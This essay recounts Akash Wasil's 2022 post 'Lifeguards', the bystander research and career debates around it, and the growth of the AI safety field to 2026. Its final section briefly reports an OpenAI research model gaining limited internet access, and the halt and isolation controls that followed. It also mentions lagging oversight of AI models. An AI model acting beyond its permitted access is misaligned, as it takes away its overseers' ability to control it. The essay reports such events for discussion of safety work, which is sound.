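# Akash Wasil's "Lifeguards" post and the case for not leaving AI risk to others

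## Why people wait for someone else: the ideas before 2022

"Lifeguards" is a short essay that Akash Wasil posted in 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most). Wasil urges people early in their careers not to assume that someone better qualified is already handling the world's large problems. One of those problems is AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Wasil bases the argument on a version of the philosopher Peter Singer's drowning child thought experiment in which lifeguards are present but do not move.

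Psychologists, philosophers, game theorists and LessWrong users had all written about this kind of waiting before 2022. Of their work, "Lifeguards" cites only Singer's, so the rest is background rather than support that Wasil claims.

### Bystanders

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York, and the New York Times reported that 38 witnesses had watched from their apartments without calling the police. Later research disputes that account, but at the time commentators took it as proof of apathy or moral decay. Two psychologists, John Darley and Bibb Latané, suspected that the witnesses failed to act because there were so many of them. Each witness could see lights and figures in other windows but couldn't tell what the others were doing. The duty to help and the blame for not helping were therefore spread across all of them, and any of them could assume that somebody had already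 phoned. People feel less obliged to act when others who could act are present, an effect called "diffusion of responsibility."

To test the idea, Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put New York University students alone in small rooms with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss personal problems with a group. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, begged for help, choked and fell silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not consult the other listeners or find out whether any of them had gone for help. In the main comparison, which used only women, the experimenters varied how many other listeners each student believed there were and timed how long she took to leave her room and tell the assistant down the corridor.

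| Other listeners | Students tested | Reported before the fit ended | Average time to report | Chance that anyone in such a group reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies a formula from the paper's footnotes. If each of n onlookers helps independently with probability P, the chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. By the end of the fit, about two minutes in, the victim's chance of getting help is practically the same in all three rows, but help comes more slowly from larger groups. Darley and Latané calculated that by 45 seconds, a lone bystander would have helped him about half the time and a group of five not at all.

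The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the man was all right. The researchers' impression was that these students were still making up their minds and had never decided against helping.

A smaller result is more relevant to lifeguards. In one version of the experiment, the other listener was a premedical student who said he sometimes worked in an emergency ward, and all five students who heard him still reported the fit. Five is a very small sample, and reporting the fit only meant walking down a corridor, which takes no special skill. The researchers distinguished reporting an emergency from intervening directly, which often takes skill or strength, and gave swimming out to a drowning person as one example of direct intervention. Waiting for someone more capable is much more reasonable when the help itself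 takes skill.

The experiment left many readers thinking that a victim in a crowd gets no help. Half a century later, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Would I be helped?*, using 219 surveillance recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by about 1.1.

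These findings are consistent with the experiment, because Darley and Latané measured one person's chance of helping, while the cameras recorded whether anybody helped. An average clip had about 16 bystanders, of whom fewer than four intervened, so help came even though most people did nothing. If 16 strangers each independently had a 14% chance of stepping in, somebody would do so 91% of the time. Philpot and colleagues state that they did not test whether each bystander becomes less willing to help as the crowd grows.

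Their figure is probably somewhat high. They counted even a calming gesture with open hands as intervention, and the cameras covered city centres full of bars. Earlier studies based on police files or on observers in bars mostly found much lower rates. People in a street, unlike the students on the intercom, can also see whether anyone has stepped forward. Someone wondering whether a slow, technical problem is being handled well is usually closer to the students' position.

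### Singer's pond

Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) answered the moral question of whether being in a crowd excuses people from helping. He was writing about refugees from East Bengal, who were dying for lack of food, shelter and medicine while rich countries gave little. His principle is that if we can prevent something very bad from happening without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He also offered a weaker version, in which any morally significant sacrifice would excuse us, and thought even that would change how people in rich countries live. He illustrated the principle with a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The man ought to wade in and pull the child out, because getting his clothes muddy is insignificant compared with the child's death.

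Singer's principle applies equally whether someone is the only person who could help or one of millions. He granted that people feel less guilty about doing nothing when they can point to others who have also done nothing. But he thought it absurd to conclude that the man at the pond is less obliged to go in if he sees other people, no further away than he is, who have noticed the child and are doing nothing.

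A harder objection is that if everyone in comfortable circumstances gave £5 to famine relief, there would be enough, so no one is obliged to give more than £5. Singer replies that the premise is hypothetical. Not everyone will give £5, and a person who knows this cannot work out what he owes by pretending otherwise. By the same reasoning, if others really are giving enough, one's own gift is needed less or not at all. The duty therefore depends on what others actually do, and so on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened anyway.

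The onlookers in Singer's example are no better placed to help than the man himself. Singer came closest to discussing lifeguards when he answered the objection that famine relief is a job for governments, and that private giving lets them escape it. He thought it at least as likely that governments would give less if no one gave privately, since they may conclude that their citizens do not care. He agreed that governments should give far more, but did not think this was a reason for anyone to wait until they did. His answer is reasonable for money, because a pound buys the same food whether it comes from a government or a private donor, but it less obviously applies to skilled work.

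### The volunteer's dilemma

The man in Singer's example does what he ought to do. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann asked what self-interested people would do in a similar situation, and called the problem the volunteer's dilemma. If at least one of N people volunteers, everyone receives a benefit b. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything. Each volunteer loses c, which is less than b. Everyone would therefore rather volunteer than see the job go undone, but would most like somebody else to do it.

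Suppose the people are all alike, cannot talk, and each stays put with the same probability q. Volunteering is worth b − c for certain. Staying put is worth b if at least one of the other N − 1 people volunteers, which happens with probability 1 − q^(N−1). In equilibrium neither choice can be better than the other, or everyone would switch to it, and so:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

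The chance that nobody acts is q multiplied by itself N times, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

Suppose the burden of volunteering is a tenth of the benefit. With two people, each volunteers 90% of the time, and the job goes undone 1% of the time. With ten people, each volunteers only about 23% of the time, and the job goes undone about 8% of the time. As the group grows, the chance that the job goes undone rises towards 10%, the ratio of burden to benefit. Adding possible helpers makes failure more likely, even though nobody in the model is confused or callous.

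Diekmann's result matches the experiment on individuals, who do help less in company, but it matches less well on groups. The intercom figures imply that the chance of somebody helping by the end of the seizure is roughly constant, and in the street recordings that chance rises with the number of people present. Real people differ in how much they mind helping, and several often help at once. In the model, any help beyond the first person's is wasted, but in many real problems it is useful, as when a second person helps hold back an attacker or a second researcher works on an unsolved question.

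The game also has other equilibria, in which one particular person volunteers and the rest rightly do nothing. Appointing a lifeguard picks one of these. This works well as long as the lifeguard swims out when needed. If he doesn't, the swimmers are worse off than they would be with no lifeguard, because they have all stopped watching the water.

### Heroic responsibility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and founded LessWrong, named an attitude meant for that situation in "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality", his novel about a Harry Potter trained in scientific thinking. In chapter 75, Harry and Hermione Granger argue about bullying at their school. Hermione says the responsible thing would have been to tell Professor McGonagall and let her handle it. Harry answers that this is only what someone playing the role of a responsible girl would do. Under what he calls heroic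 responsibility, "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault", even if you told a teacher, followed the rules or tried your best. LessWrong's reference page *Heroic Responsibility* defines it as the responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of it on to others.

Readers were arguing about the passage by August 2012. One worry was that if many people took heroic responsibility for their own values, a few with destructive values could ruin things for everybody, since destroying is easier than helping. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, then a new nurse, wrote the fullest early discussion in October 2014, in a LessWrong post that drew 216 comments.

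Dixon-Luinenburg compared Harry's speech with a description of hospital life by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. In Alexander's account, a specialist orders a scan without knowing how it works, a technician runs it with only a vague idea why, and a pharmacist doses a drug for a patient he has never met, yet somehow the patient gets better. A newcomer has to learn to be a good gear in this machine. She agreed that the machine needed fixing, but doubted that a worker could fix it by taking heroic responsibility for one corner of it. She predicted that if average people in average conditions took up the idea, they would get in one another's way and 99% of them would quit within a year. She wrote that the idea had become part of her own values and that she would probably leave nursing, but she did not intend to recommend it to the other nurses on her unit.

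One reader took the objection further than she had, arguing that a patient's health should never depend on one person choosing to be heroic and that hospitals should build teams and habits that work quietly every time. Another pointed out that a hospital where everyone is responsible for everything cannot hold anyone to account for a particular mistake.

The best defense of Harry's rule was that you may tell the teacher as long as you don't treat the matter as closed once you have. A critic had proposed telling McGonagall, watching what happens, and going further if the bullying continues, which he thought more sensible than Harry's plan. A defender answered that this was an excellent example of heroic responsibility. Read that way, the idea is compatible with good teams, and much of the quarrel was about Harry's melodramatic manner. But the most natural reading of the speech is harsher,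 and readers prone to anxiety objected that "it's always your fault" is useless or harmful advice for people who already blame themselves for everything.

The same critic made a point that holds under either reading. He argued that people who fail to act often feel responsible enough but do not know when the system is about to fail, or what they could do if it did. Dixon-Luinenburg's example supports this. She had looked after a very ill man who spent days struggling to breathe while his doctor, for defensible reasons, put off using a ventilator. She badly wanted a better option, but caring more would not have helped her find one.

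### When experts have left something undone

Yudkowsky joined the 2014 discussion with an example of his own. His partner had seasonal affective disorder, a depression that comes with dark winters, and the light-boxes sold for it had not worked well enough. He had ordered 25 LED bulbs to build her an artificial sky, and doubted he would have done so without his "strange concept of responsibility". By the time he retold the story in his book "Inadequate Equilibria" (2017), there were about 130 bulbs and her symptoms seemed to have gone. One patient with no comparison group is weak medical evidence, but Yudkowsky was interested in why so few people try such a thing. They assume that if more light worked, some diligent researcher would have tested it and doctors would already prescribe it.

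The book is about when that assumption is safe. In a stock market it mostly is, because anyone who spots a mistake in a price can make money by correcting it, so easy mistakes disappear. Elsewhere there may be no such reward. The people who decide may not be the ones who benefit; those who know better may have no way to prove it to those who decide; or everybody may be stuck in an arrangement that no one can profitably leave on their own, as when scientists chase publications because their rivals do. Under any of these conditions, capable experts can leave useful work undone for years. Yudkowsky applied this to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the small AI-alignment organisation where he worked. He argued that because it lived on individual donations, it could attempt long, risky research that would harm an academic career. His claim was about incentives, though listeners tended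 to hear a boast that its staff were cleverer than professors. Such incentives leave a group free to try neglected work, but they don't ensure that it will do the work well.

Yudkowsky was equally worried about readers who would find broken systems everywhere. Someone who detects failure every time he looks for it, whether or not it is there, learns nothing from looking. Yudkowsky's examples from his own life point both ways. He once feared that a girlfriend was having a stroke while the emergency-room staff stayed calm, and it turned out to be her first migraine. Another time, a dermatologist's steroid cream did nothing for his dandruff, and eight years later he cured it with an imported antifungal shampoo he had read about online. A reader on the EA Forum observed that the second example is weaker than it looks, because doctors often treat the most likely cause first and expect the patient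 to come back if that fails, and Yudkowsky had not gone back.

His advice was to judge each field separately, ask how much work it would take to do better, and check the results whenever possible. He added that picking the right side in a dispute between experts takes far less work than making an original contribution to a reasonably healthy field. The advice suits his examples. Someone who tries a shampoo can find out within weeks whether the dermatologist missed something, and someone who fills a ceiling with bulbs can tell within a winter or two whether they work. The advice is much less useful for problems where an outsider might work for years before learning whether the experts had overlooked anything.

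## The 2022 post: its argument and its readers' objections

AI alignment is a problem of that kind, and Akash Wasil wrote *Lifeguards* for people who had not yet worked on it. Wasil, a former doctoral student in clinical psychology who went into AI safety, published the two-minute post on the EA Forum on 10 June 2022 and on LessWrong five days later. He is the only listed author, but he writes that people ask "us" for career advice and never says who else he means. The other person may be Olivia, whom he credits on the EA Forum, without a surname, with inventing the lifeguard story. On LessWrong he credits the story to "someone", but the two texts are otherwise practically identical.

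### The pond, Alice and the caveats

Wasil opens with a later telling of Singer's drowning-child story, in which the pond is knee-deep and you look for a parent or babysitter and find nobody. In Olivia's version, the parents and babysitters are all there, along with many lifeguards, but none of them moves, even when you scream at the lifeguards. You have never pulled a child out of the water and aren't sure you could.

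That doubt changes the problem, because Singer's principle applies to harms we are able to prevent, and Olivia's passer-by, unlike Singer's, doesn't know that they can prevent this one. It is unclear why an adult would doubt this in a knee-deep pond, so the reader has to imagine deeper water. The onlookers are different too. Singer's had no special skill, but trained lifeguards who stay put may have missed the child or may know something you don't.

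Wasil then introduces Alice, an imaginary college junior. He imagines asking her whether she has considered trying to solve alignment from first principles, founding an organisation in an area unrelated to her degree, or building a community in a part of the world she has never visited. Alice answers that there must be people far more qualified, and that this is surely their responsibility. Wasil grants that any of the three options might be "an awful fit", and he doesn't mind if she turns them all down. He objects that she never considers them, because she hasn't given herself permission to. He adds that her assumption is often false in EA, where sometimes no experienced team is on its way and "There is just us". His examples are alignment and refuges, which are shelters where some people could survive a global catastrophe.

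Wasil ends with caveats. More capable people may be about to step in. The lifeguards may have a good reason for staying out, because the child isn't really drowning or because jumping in would make it drown faster. Jumping in may also discourage the lifeguards from helping, if they think you have things under control or don't want to interfere. Wasil tells readers to watch for these situations and look for ways to limit the damage. But he concludes that sometimes the child is drowning and the lifeguards won't act: "Either you will save them, or they will drown."

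### A modest conclusion and a stronger one

Wasil never sets his argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Some very large problems have experts or institutions that one would expect to deal with them.
2. Those experts sometimes fail to act, and among the problems EA cares about this happens often.
3. People early in their careers tend to assume that the experts are acting, and so dismiss ambitious options without looking at them.
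4. Looking costs little compared with what could be lost if nobody acts.
5. So people early in their careers should look seriously at ambitious options, and should check whether anyone has the problem in hand.

Wasil doesn't state the fourth premise, but it is hard to dispute, since a few days of reading and asking around don't commit Alice to anything. The second premise needs evidence, and he gives none. Outside the quoted pond story, he uses the word "sometimes" nine times, and a claim that something sometimes happens is nearly impossible to refute. "Often" is a claim about frequency, and how far Alice should go beyond looking depends on that frequency. If experts have neglected half of the important problems, she should expect to find real gaps, but if they have neglected one in fifty, she should check quickly and expect to find somebody already working on the problem.

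The last line of the post goes well beyond the fifth step, because it suggests that the outcome is up to you. To support that, Wasil would need to add that no other bystander will act either, that you can do the job, and that trying won't make matters worse. Read literally, the line is true whenever nobody else is going to help, even if you can't swim.

Wasil also shifts from "we" to a single reader by the end of the post. Earlier, he says that either we build the refuges or they go unbuilt, and "we" there means a movement of thousands of people. His parallel sentence about alignment, that we either figure it out or we don't, would be true whatever anybody did.

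### Reception

By the end of October 2025, *Lifeguards* had 11 comments and 69 points on the EA Forum. Points are votes weighted by the voter's standing. An essay on AI risk posted there the same day had 144 points. Only a few later posts link to *Lifeguards*, including another by Wasil and a directory of every forum post about choosing a career.

On LessWrong the post had 12 points and three comments, mostly jokes. In one, the rescuer realises that he is a character in a thought experiment and will vanish, along with the child, when the scenario ends. Another reader joked that anyone who saw such lifeguards should suspect they were dreaming. This is also a fair point, because trained lifeguards who ignore both a drowning toddler and a screaming adult are so odd that a sensible observer would first ask what she had misunderstood.

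The EA Forum readers were more serious and mostly friendly. Several agreed that newcomers defer too much. Their objections were about what the story leaves out.

### Would someone else have done it anyway?

One reader liked the story but thought the "only I can do this" mindset was inaccurate. This was probably Benjamin Hilton, since a later comment says he had objected to the idea that "we have to save the world". The reader pointed out that EA accounts for a small fraction of recent progress against global poverty. Even a completely new idea is rarely yours alone, because other people know much the same things and will soon think of it too. Your counterfactual impact may then be only that the result comes sooner.

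This can greatly shrink an estimate. Suppose a project would do the same amount of good in each of the next 20 years, and someone else would start it two years later if you didn't. By starting now, you add two years of benefit, a tenth of what the project achieves, plus whatever the other person does with the time you save them. Refuges may have been an example. Four days after Wasil's post, another EA Forum user announced the launch of a project on shelters against bioweapons. The announcement didn't guarantee that a shelter would be built, but it showed that others were interested in the idea.

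The discount is much smaller for work with a deadline. An alignment method that arrives two years after the AI system that needed it is useless, like a lifeguard who sets off five minutes late to save a drowning toddler. The timing objection is therefore strong mainly against projects that can wait. Hilton also expected more people to take up existential risks over time, for instance after "warning shots", meaning AI accidents small enough to survive and alarming enough to change minds. If he was right, a newcomer should favour work that will be most valuable before those people arrive.

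Trevor Levin, a former co-president of Harvard's EA group who commented on the post as levin, later thought that people in EA pay too much attention to how crowded a problem is. In a forum comment collected in *All of tlevin's Comments + Replies*, he called neglectedness a "disaster for EA", while admitting that he was exaggerating. He proposed asking only whether it would be good to solve a problem and whether you can solve it, but then edited his comment to concede that whether someone else will solve it "seems quite relevant".

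tlevin's view of political campaigning gives Wasil's argument more support. Many people work on campaigns, yet tlevin thought the field was full of easy improvements that nobody had made. So a student who sees a crowded field can't conclude that somebody is already doing the particular job she has in mind.

### Alligators

Levin and Jake McKinnon began their 2022 comment by asking who the lifeguards are. They thought *Lifeguards* was obviously right if the lifeguards are the world's general experts and authorities, who mostly don't see the danger or don't care. They were less sure it was right if the lifeguards are respected people within EA. They agreed that the typical EA member defers too much and should build her own picture of the problem, even if it starts as a copy of someone else's.

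But sometimes the lifeguards are staying out because the water is "full of alligators or something". Levin and McKinnon's example is the common beginner's plan to build an aligned AI before anybody builds a dangerous one. One obvious problem is that this adds another competitor to a race in which everyone already has reasons to cut corners. A newcomer who has learned from the story that the lifeguards are asleep will ignore them when they explain why her plan is dangerous.

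Wasil's caveat about making the child drown faster covers much of the same danger. Levin and McKinnon add a way to check for it. They advised starting from the assumption that an untried idea is probably a bad one. If you still have reasons to think it good, they suggested asking the lifeguards whether they have already considered it. This advice would be useless in Olivia's story, where you have screamed and nobody has reacted, but real experts sometimes answer, and you can then judge their reasons.

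The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg had already described a more general version of the problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one member of a group can start something that affects everybody. Suppose five people independently consider a project that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that somebody launches it is 41%, rising to 88% with twenty people.

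Darley and Latané's bystander formula also applies to harmful acts. When anyone may step forward, a larger group makes both a rescue and a harmful mistake more likely.

If the five compared notes and went ahead only when at least three were in favour, the chance of launching the harmful project would fall below 1%. But if each also has a 10% chance of misjudging a good project as harmful, giving each of them a veto would block 41% of good projects. The arithmetic therefore supports consulting the lifeguards, but not waiting until all of them agree. These figures hold only if people make their mistakes independently. Five people who have read the same essays may well make the same mistake, which would make a vote much less of a safeguard.

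A lot also depends on whether the other four have considered the project. Suppose it was equally likely to be good or harmful to begin with, and each person judges correctly nine times in ten. If you favour it and the other four have each considered and rejected it, the odds are 729 to 1 that you are wrong. If they have never thought about it, their inaction is no evidence, and the odds are 9 to 1 that you are right. Wasil's argument depends on the second situation being common. You can't tell which situation you are in just by seeing that nobody has acted, so Levin and McKinnon's advice to ask is more useful than a general resolution to be bold or humble.

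Another reader replied that an idea that is probably bad can still be worth trying, since a random research direction that leads nowhere seldom hurts anyone. But the reader thought some attempts to coordinate a community do harm when they fail, because they use up a shared resource and get in the way of other attempts. In those cases, the inaction of others is a reason to hesitate. The reader also favoured asking people why they haven't done something, and expected the usual answer to be lack of time.

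Of Alice's three options, solving alignment from first principles is the most ambitious, but it is probably the safest to attempt badly. Failure would mostly waste her own time, unless her research also made AI systems more capable. Building a community in a country she doesn't know sounds more modest but is riskier, because later organisers would have to deal with the effects of a poor first impression.

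Asking lifeguards has its limits too, because they change their minds. Levin once urged people early in their careers to try technical AI safety research. In May 2023 he withdrew that advice and told most of them to work on AI governance. By then, governance seemed more tractable to him than it had before, and alignment research seemed less so.

### Learning to swim first

Student EA groups often tell undergraduates that most of their impact will come from their careers, and that university is for gaining skills. One reader of *Lifeguards*, who usually gave this advice, found it strange that Wasil never mentions becoming a lifeguard. The reader argued that people who can't swim very well, carry a child out of the water or do CPR would save far more children by training and coming back. But the reader allowed that untrained people should try if the children might be drowning now and at no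 other time, and that they might have to invent lifeguarding from scratch if lifeguard school might destroy their ability to notice drowning children.

In the pond example, training first looks absurd only because toddlers drown in minutes. Researchers had been working on alignment for years before 2022, and a student could reasonably expect it to still be unsolved when she graduated. How much training is too much depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives, which nobody knew. Wasil partly answers this objection by noting that sometimes there is no standard job or internship to slot into, since a young field may have no established training to offer.

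Levin and McKinnon took a middle position. They thought many capable people were already working sensibly on alignment, but that the problem was extremely hard and needed more great lifeguards. By this they meant people who had read the existing researchers' work and talked to them, with or without the usual credentials. Another commenter thought most value comes from people working in their roles or alongside others, and that only some opportunities need an individual to take a risk alone.

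None of this weakens the modest version of Wasil's argument. If Alice looks carefully at alignment and decides to study machine learning for three years first, she has done what he asked.

### The cost to the rescuer

Wasil's caveats concern the child and the lifeguards, but not the person who jumps in. One reader agreed that junior members should be less deferential, but found no concern in the post for the well-being of people who took the advice, and worried about a tone of "act now, it's all on you". This reader found heroic responsibility beautiful but had seen people burn themselves out over promising projects. The reader thought a better story would involve repeated rescues, so that the rescuer had to save some strength for the next one.

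Levin later gave a first-hand account of burning out. Thanksgiving 2022, on 24 November, was his first full day off since 10 July, and he was proud of that. He then went to Berkeley expecting a restful few weeks, but took on far more than he could manage. He describes his burnout as an active resentment of work he had deeply enjoyed a month or two earlier. He stayed fairly productive, but he couldn't get excited about future projects, stopped looking into new ones and avoided conversations with people doing the kind of work he wanted to do. Long holidays helped less than he had hoped, so he planned to build more rest into ordinary weeks.

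He doesn't blame *Lifeguards* or any other essay, and one person's account can't show how common this is. But he lost his ambition, the quality Wasil was trying to encourage. Believing that children will drown unless you personally save them might exhaust someone, though looking seriously at an option is unlikely to.

### One view of alignment among several

Vaidehi Agarwalla passed on a friend's criticism of the post's links. The friend expected many undergraduates to read the post, and noticed that Wasil linked to two articles written from the perspective of Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That perspective is unusually bleak, and the friend thought Wasil had presented it as though everyone accepted it. The friend added that several alignment researchers do have plans, even if they doubt the plans will work.

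Wasil could answer the last point, since he had written only that sometimes "there is no plan that works", and a plan its own author doubts may be an example. The complaint about presentation is harder to answer, because a student who follows two links and finds much the same pessimism in both can't tell that other researchers disagree. Some readers made a similar complaint that September about another of Wasil's posts, which listed beliefs common among EA's leaders. They thought he was passing off the opinions of a small circle in Berkeley as settled background. Others were glad to see the beliefs stated openly so that people could question them.

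Another commenter blamed the bleakness on treating alignment as all or nothing. This reader thought that progress on such problems is usually gradual and that partial solutions were the most EA and LessWrong could realistically achieve. The reader also believed humanity would probably avoid an existential catastrophe, but gave little argument for this, and gradual progress can still be too slow.

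The point about degrees does expose a weakness in the story, though. A child either drowns or doesn't, so a rescuer at the pond has to succeed outright. If partial progress on alignment is worth having, Alice could be useful without being able to do the whole job. That is a better reason for her to consider working on it than the thought that everything depends on her.

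## Whether anyone else was coming: 2022 to 2026

Wasil gave alignment as an example of a problem where sometimes no experienced team is on its way. Later in 2022 Stephen McAleese, a contributor to the EA Forum, tried to count everyone who worked full-time on AI safety, a field that includes alignment as well as policy work on the risks of advanced AI. He listed the organisations he knew of, estimated each one's staff from its website, its publications or people who worked there, and added independent researchers. His total was about 400 people worldwide, with 300 in technical research and 100 in everything else. Most other estimates from that year put the number of technical researchers between 100 and 200, and a reader who checked McAleese's non-technical list thought the number was closer to 55.

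### "No crack team"

In March 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI's alignment team later that year, set McAleese's 300 against perhaps 100,000 researchers in machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. In *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on his blog For Our Posterity, he wrote that there was "no secret elite SEAL team coming to save the day". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.)

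His ratio of 300 to 1 probably overstates the gap, since many of the 100,000 weren't trying to build general-purpose AI. His rough figures for individual companies make a fairer comparison. He thought about 7 of OpenAI's 400 people were working on how to align systems more capable than their supervisors, compared with 10 to 20 of more than 1,000 at DeepMind and 20 to 30 of a little over 100 at Anthropic. By his figures, the shortage was severe at OpenAI and DeepMind and much milder at Anthropic.

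Aschenbrenner was just as worried about what the 300 were doing. He thought many of them were working on theory with little connection to real AI models. He expected the companies' main method, training models on human ratings, to fail once models produced work too complicated for people to judge. Yet he put the chance of an extinction-level AI catastrophe over 20 years at only about 5%. He thought alignment was solvable, and he expected society to respond late but forcefully, as it had to covid in early 2020.

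He repeated the warning in June 2024 in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays predicting superintelligence before 2030. In the last chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he wrote that the scariest realisation was that "there is no crack team coming to handle this". He guessed that a few hundred people understood what was about to happen, and said he probably knew, or was one introduction away from, everyone who could plausibly run a national AI project. This is an insider's impression, and he would have found only a small number of competent people by looking among his acquaintances. He was also writing mainly about those insiders and their duties, whereas Wasil had been writing for students.

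### How many came

McAleese counted again in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), this time using an AI research tool to find organisations and then visiting their websites to estimate their staff. He found about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in all. Of the 68 technical organisations still active, 30 were founded in 2023 or later, after Wasil published his post, and they employed about 240 of the 620 technical workers on his list, or nearly two in five.

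The figures include both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said that his group had about 18 technical people, while McAleese listed 10, and that the list missed many academics and Chinese institutes. McAleese also listed 25 non-technical staff at a Cambridge centre, but a member of the centre thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks. The technical list includes one organisation twice. The two years aren't quite comparable, because about 80 of the 300 people counted in 2022 were independents, trainees or academics outside the listed organisations, and the 2025 list mostly leaves out this group. The number of technical staff at organisations may therefore have more than doubled. The fivefold rise in non-technical work is less reliable, since the later list includes campaigners and broad policy institutes.

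The number of people building AI was rising too. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, published in June 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States held jobs designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling or deploying AI systems. CSET trained a classifier to identify advertisements for such jobs, then used employee profiles to estimate how many people held them. The total is around 470 times the number of safety workers McAleese had found worldwide. The ratio hasn't necessarily worsened since Aschenbrenner's 300 to 1, because CSET counted many engineers he would not have counted as researchers.

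Growth rates are a better guide to whether safety was catching up. McAleese's fitted growth in technical safety staff was 21% a year, while a reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* guessed that work on making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. The reader noted that the number of machine-learning papers had been doubling about every two years and that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees to 3,000 since 2021. Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 later that year, according to The Information. It had about 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Many of those people presumably sell or support products, so research grew less than the total headcount.

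Published papers suggest the opposite trend. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers at major AI conferences, found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. *Brainrot* (2026) counts about 600 in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025, but the share rose only from 9% to 12%. The second count probably uses a wider definition of safety, and its largest topic is "information hazards", such as chatbots revealing things they shouldn't. Much of this work would not have reassured Aschenbrenner, who sharply distinguished stopping a chatbot from saying bad things from controlling a system that outsmarts its overseers.

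### A queue of beginners

By 2026 plenty of people wanted to work on AI safety. Research fellowships in the field were on course to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people that year, about twice as many as McAleese had found in the entire field a year earlier. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Organisations still struggled to hire because they were short of experienced people who could work without supervision or manage the newcomers. One of them, METR, is a non-profit that tests how capable and how dangerous new AI models are. It had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. She said METR could raise the money to become many times larger, but a shortage of talent was holding it back.

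If Alice, Wasil's imaginary student, applied for a junior research place in 2026, she would now be right to think that many others were applying, some of them better qualified. The gaps were in work she couldn't yet do. The reader who wanted Wasil to mention training as a lifeguard therefore has a stronger case than in 2022, provided there is still time to train.

### What Wasil did next

Wasil acted on the belief that nobody else was coming. In September 2022 he was mentoring people new to AI safety. That November he and two co-authors published "Ways to buy time", which listed ways to delay dangerous AI until alignment research had advanced further, such as demonstrating alignment failures to AI researchers and helping companies agree on safety standards. In May and June 2023 he held 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff, which he described that December. He had been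 a doctoral student in clinical psychology, so this was much the kind of leap he had asked Alice to consider.

In 2024 Wasil argued that AI companies received too little criticism. Everybody benefits when someone points out a broken commitment or a weak safety plan, but the critic may give up any chance of working at the company. This resembles Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, except that a second critic is often useful. The same year he was lead author of a paper on how countries could verify an international agreement on AI. It examined ten methods of detecting forbidden training runs or hidden data centres.

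He evidently took his own advice and kept moving towards work he thought too few people were doing. It is hard to tell what changed because of his work, since someone else might have briefed the same congressional staff a few months later. One career also cannot show how the advice works out in general, because people who followed it and got nowhere are much less likely to have written about it.

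### The lifeguards of 2026

Several governments now employ people to watch for dangerous AI, which none of them did on this scale in June 2022. McAleese lists 50 technical and 25 governance staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, 10 people at its American counterpart, and 50 at the European AI Office. The British government set up its institute in 2023 to test models but did not give it the power to block a release. In December 2026 the institute warned policymakers that monitoring of AI models was advancing too slowly compared with the models, according to the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI.

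American politics had shifted as well. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the new Super Intelligence Force had first met in October and had commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. They also reported that political fundraising groups favouring AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections, while a rival group that had started with more than $100 million reported no new donations in the previous quarter. Binding rules for companies were still several steps away.

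The people best placed to stop a dangerous training run work at the company running it, and OpenAI showed in the autumn that a company will sometimes do so. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes it made. Frontier training now has no live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI acted as a lifeguard here, but only after the model had gained access, and it decided for itself how long the pause should last.

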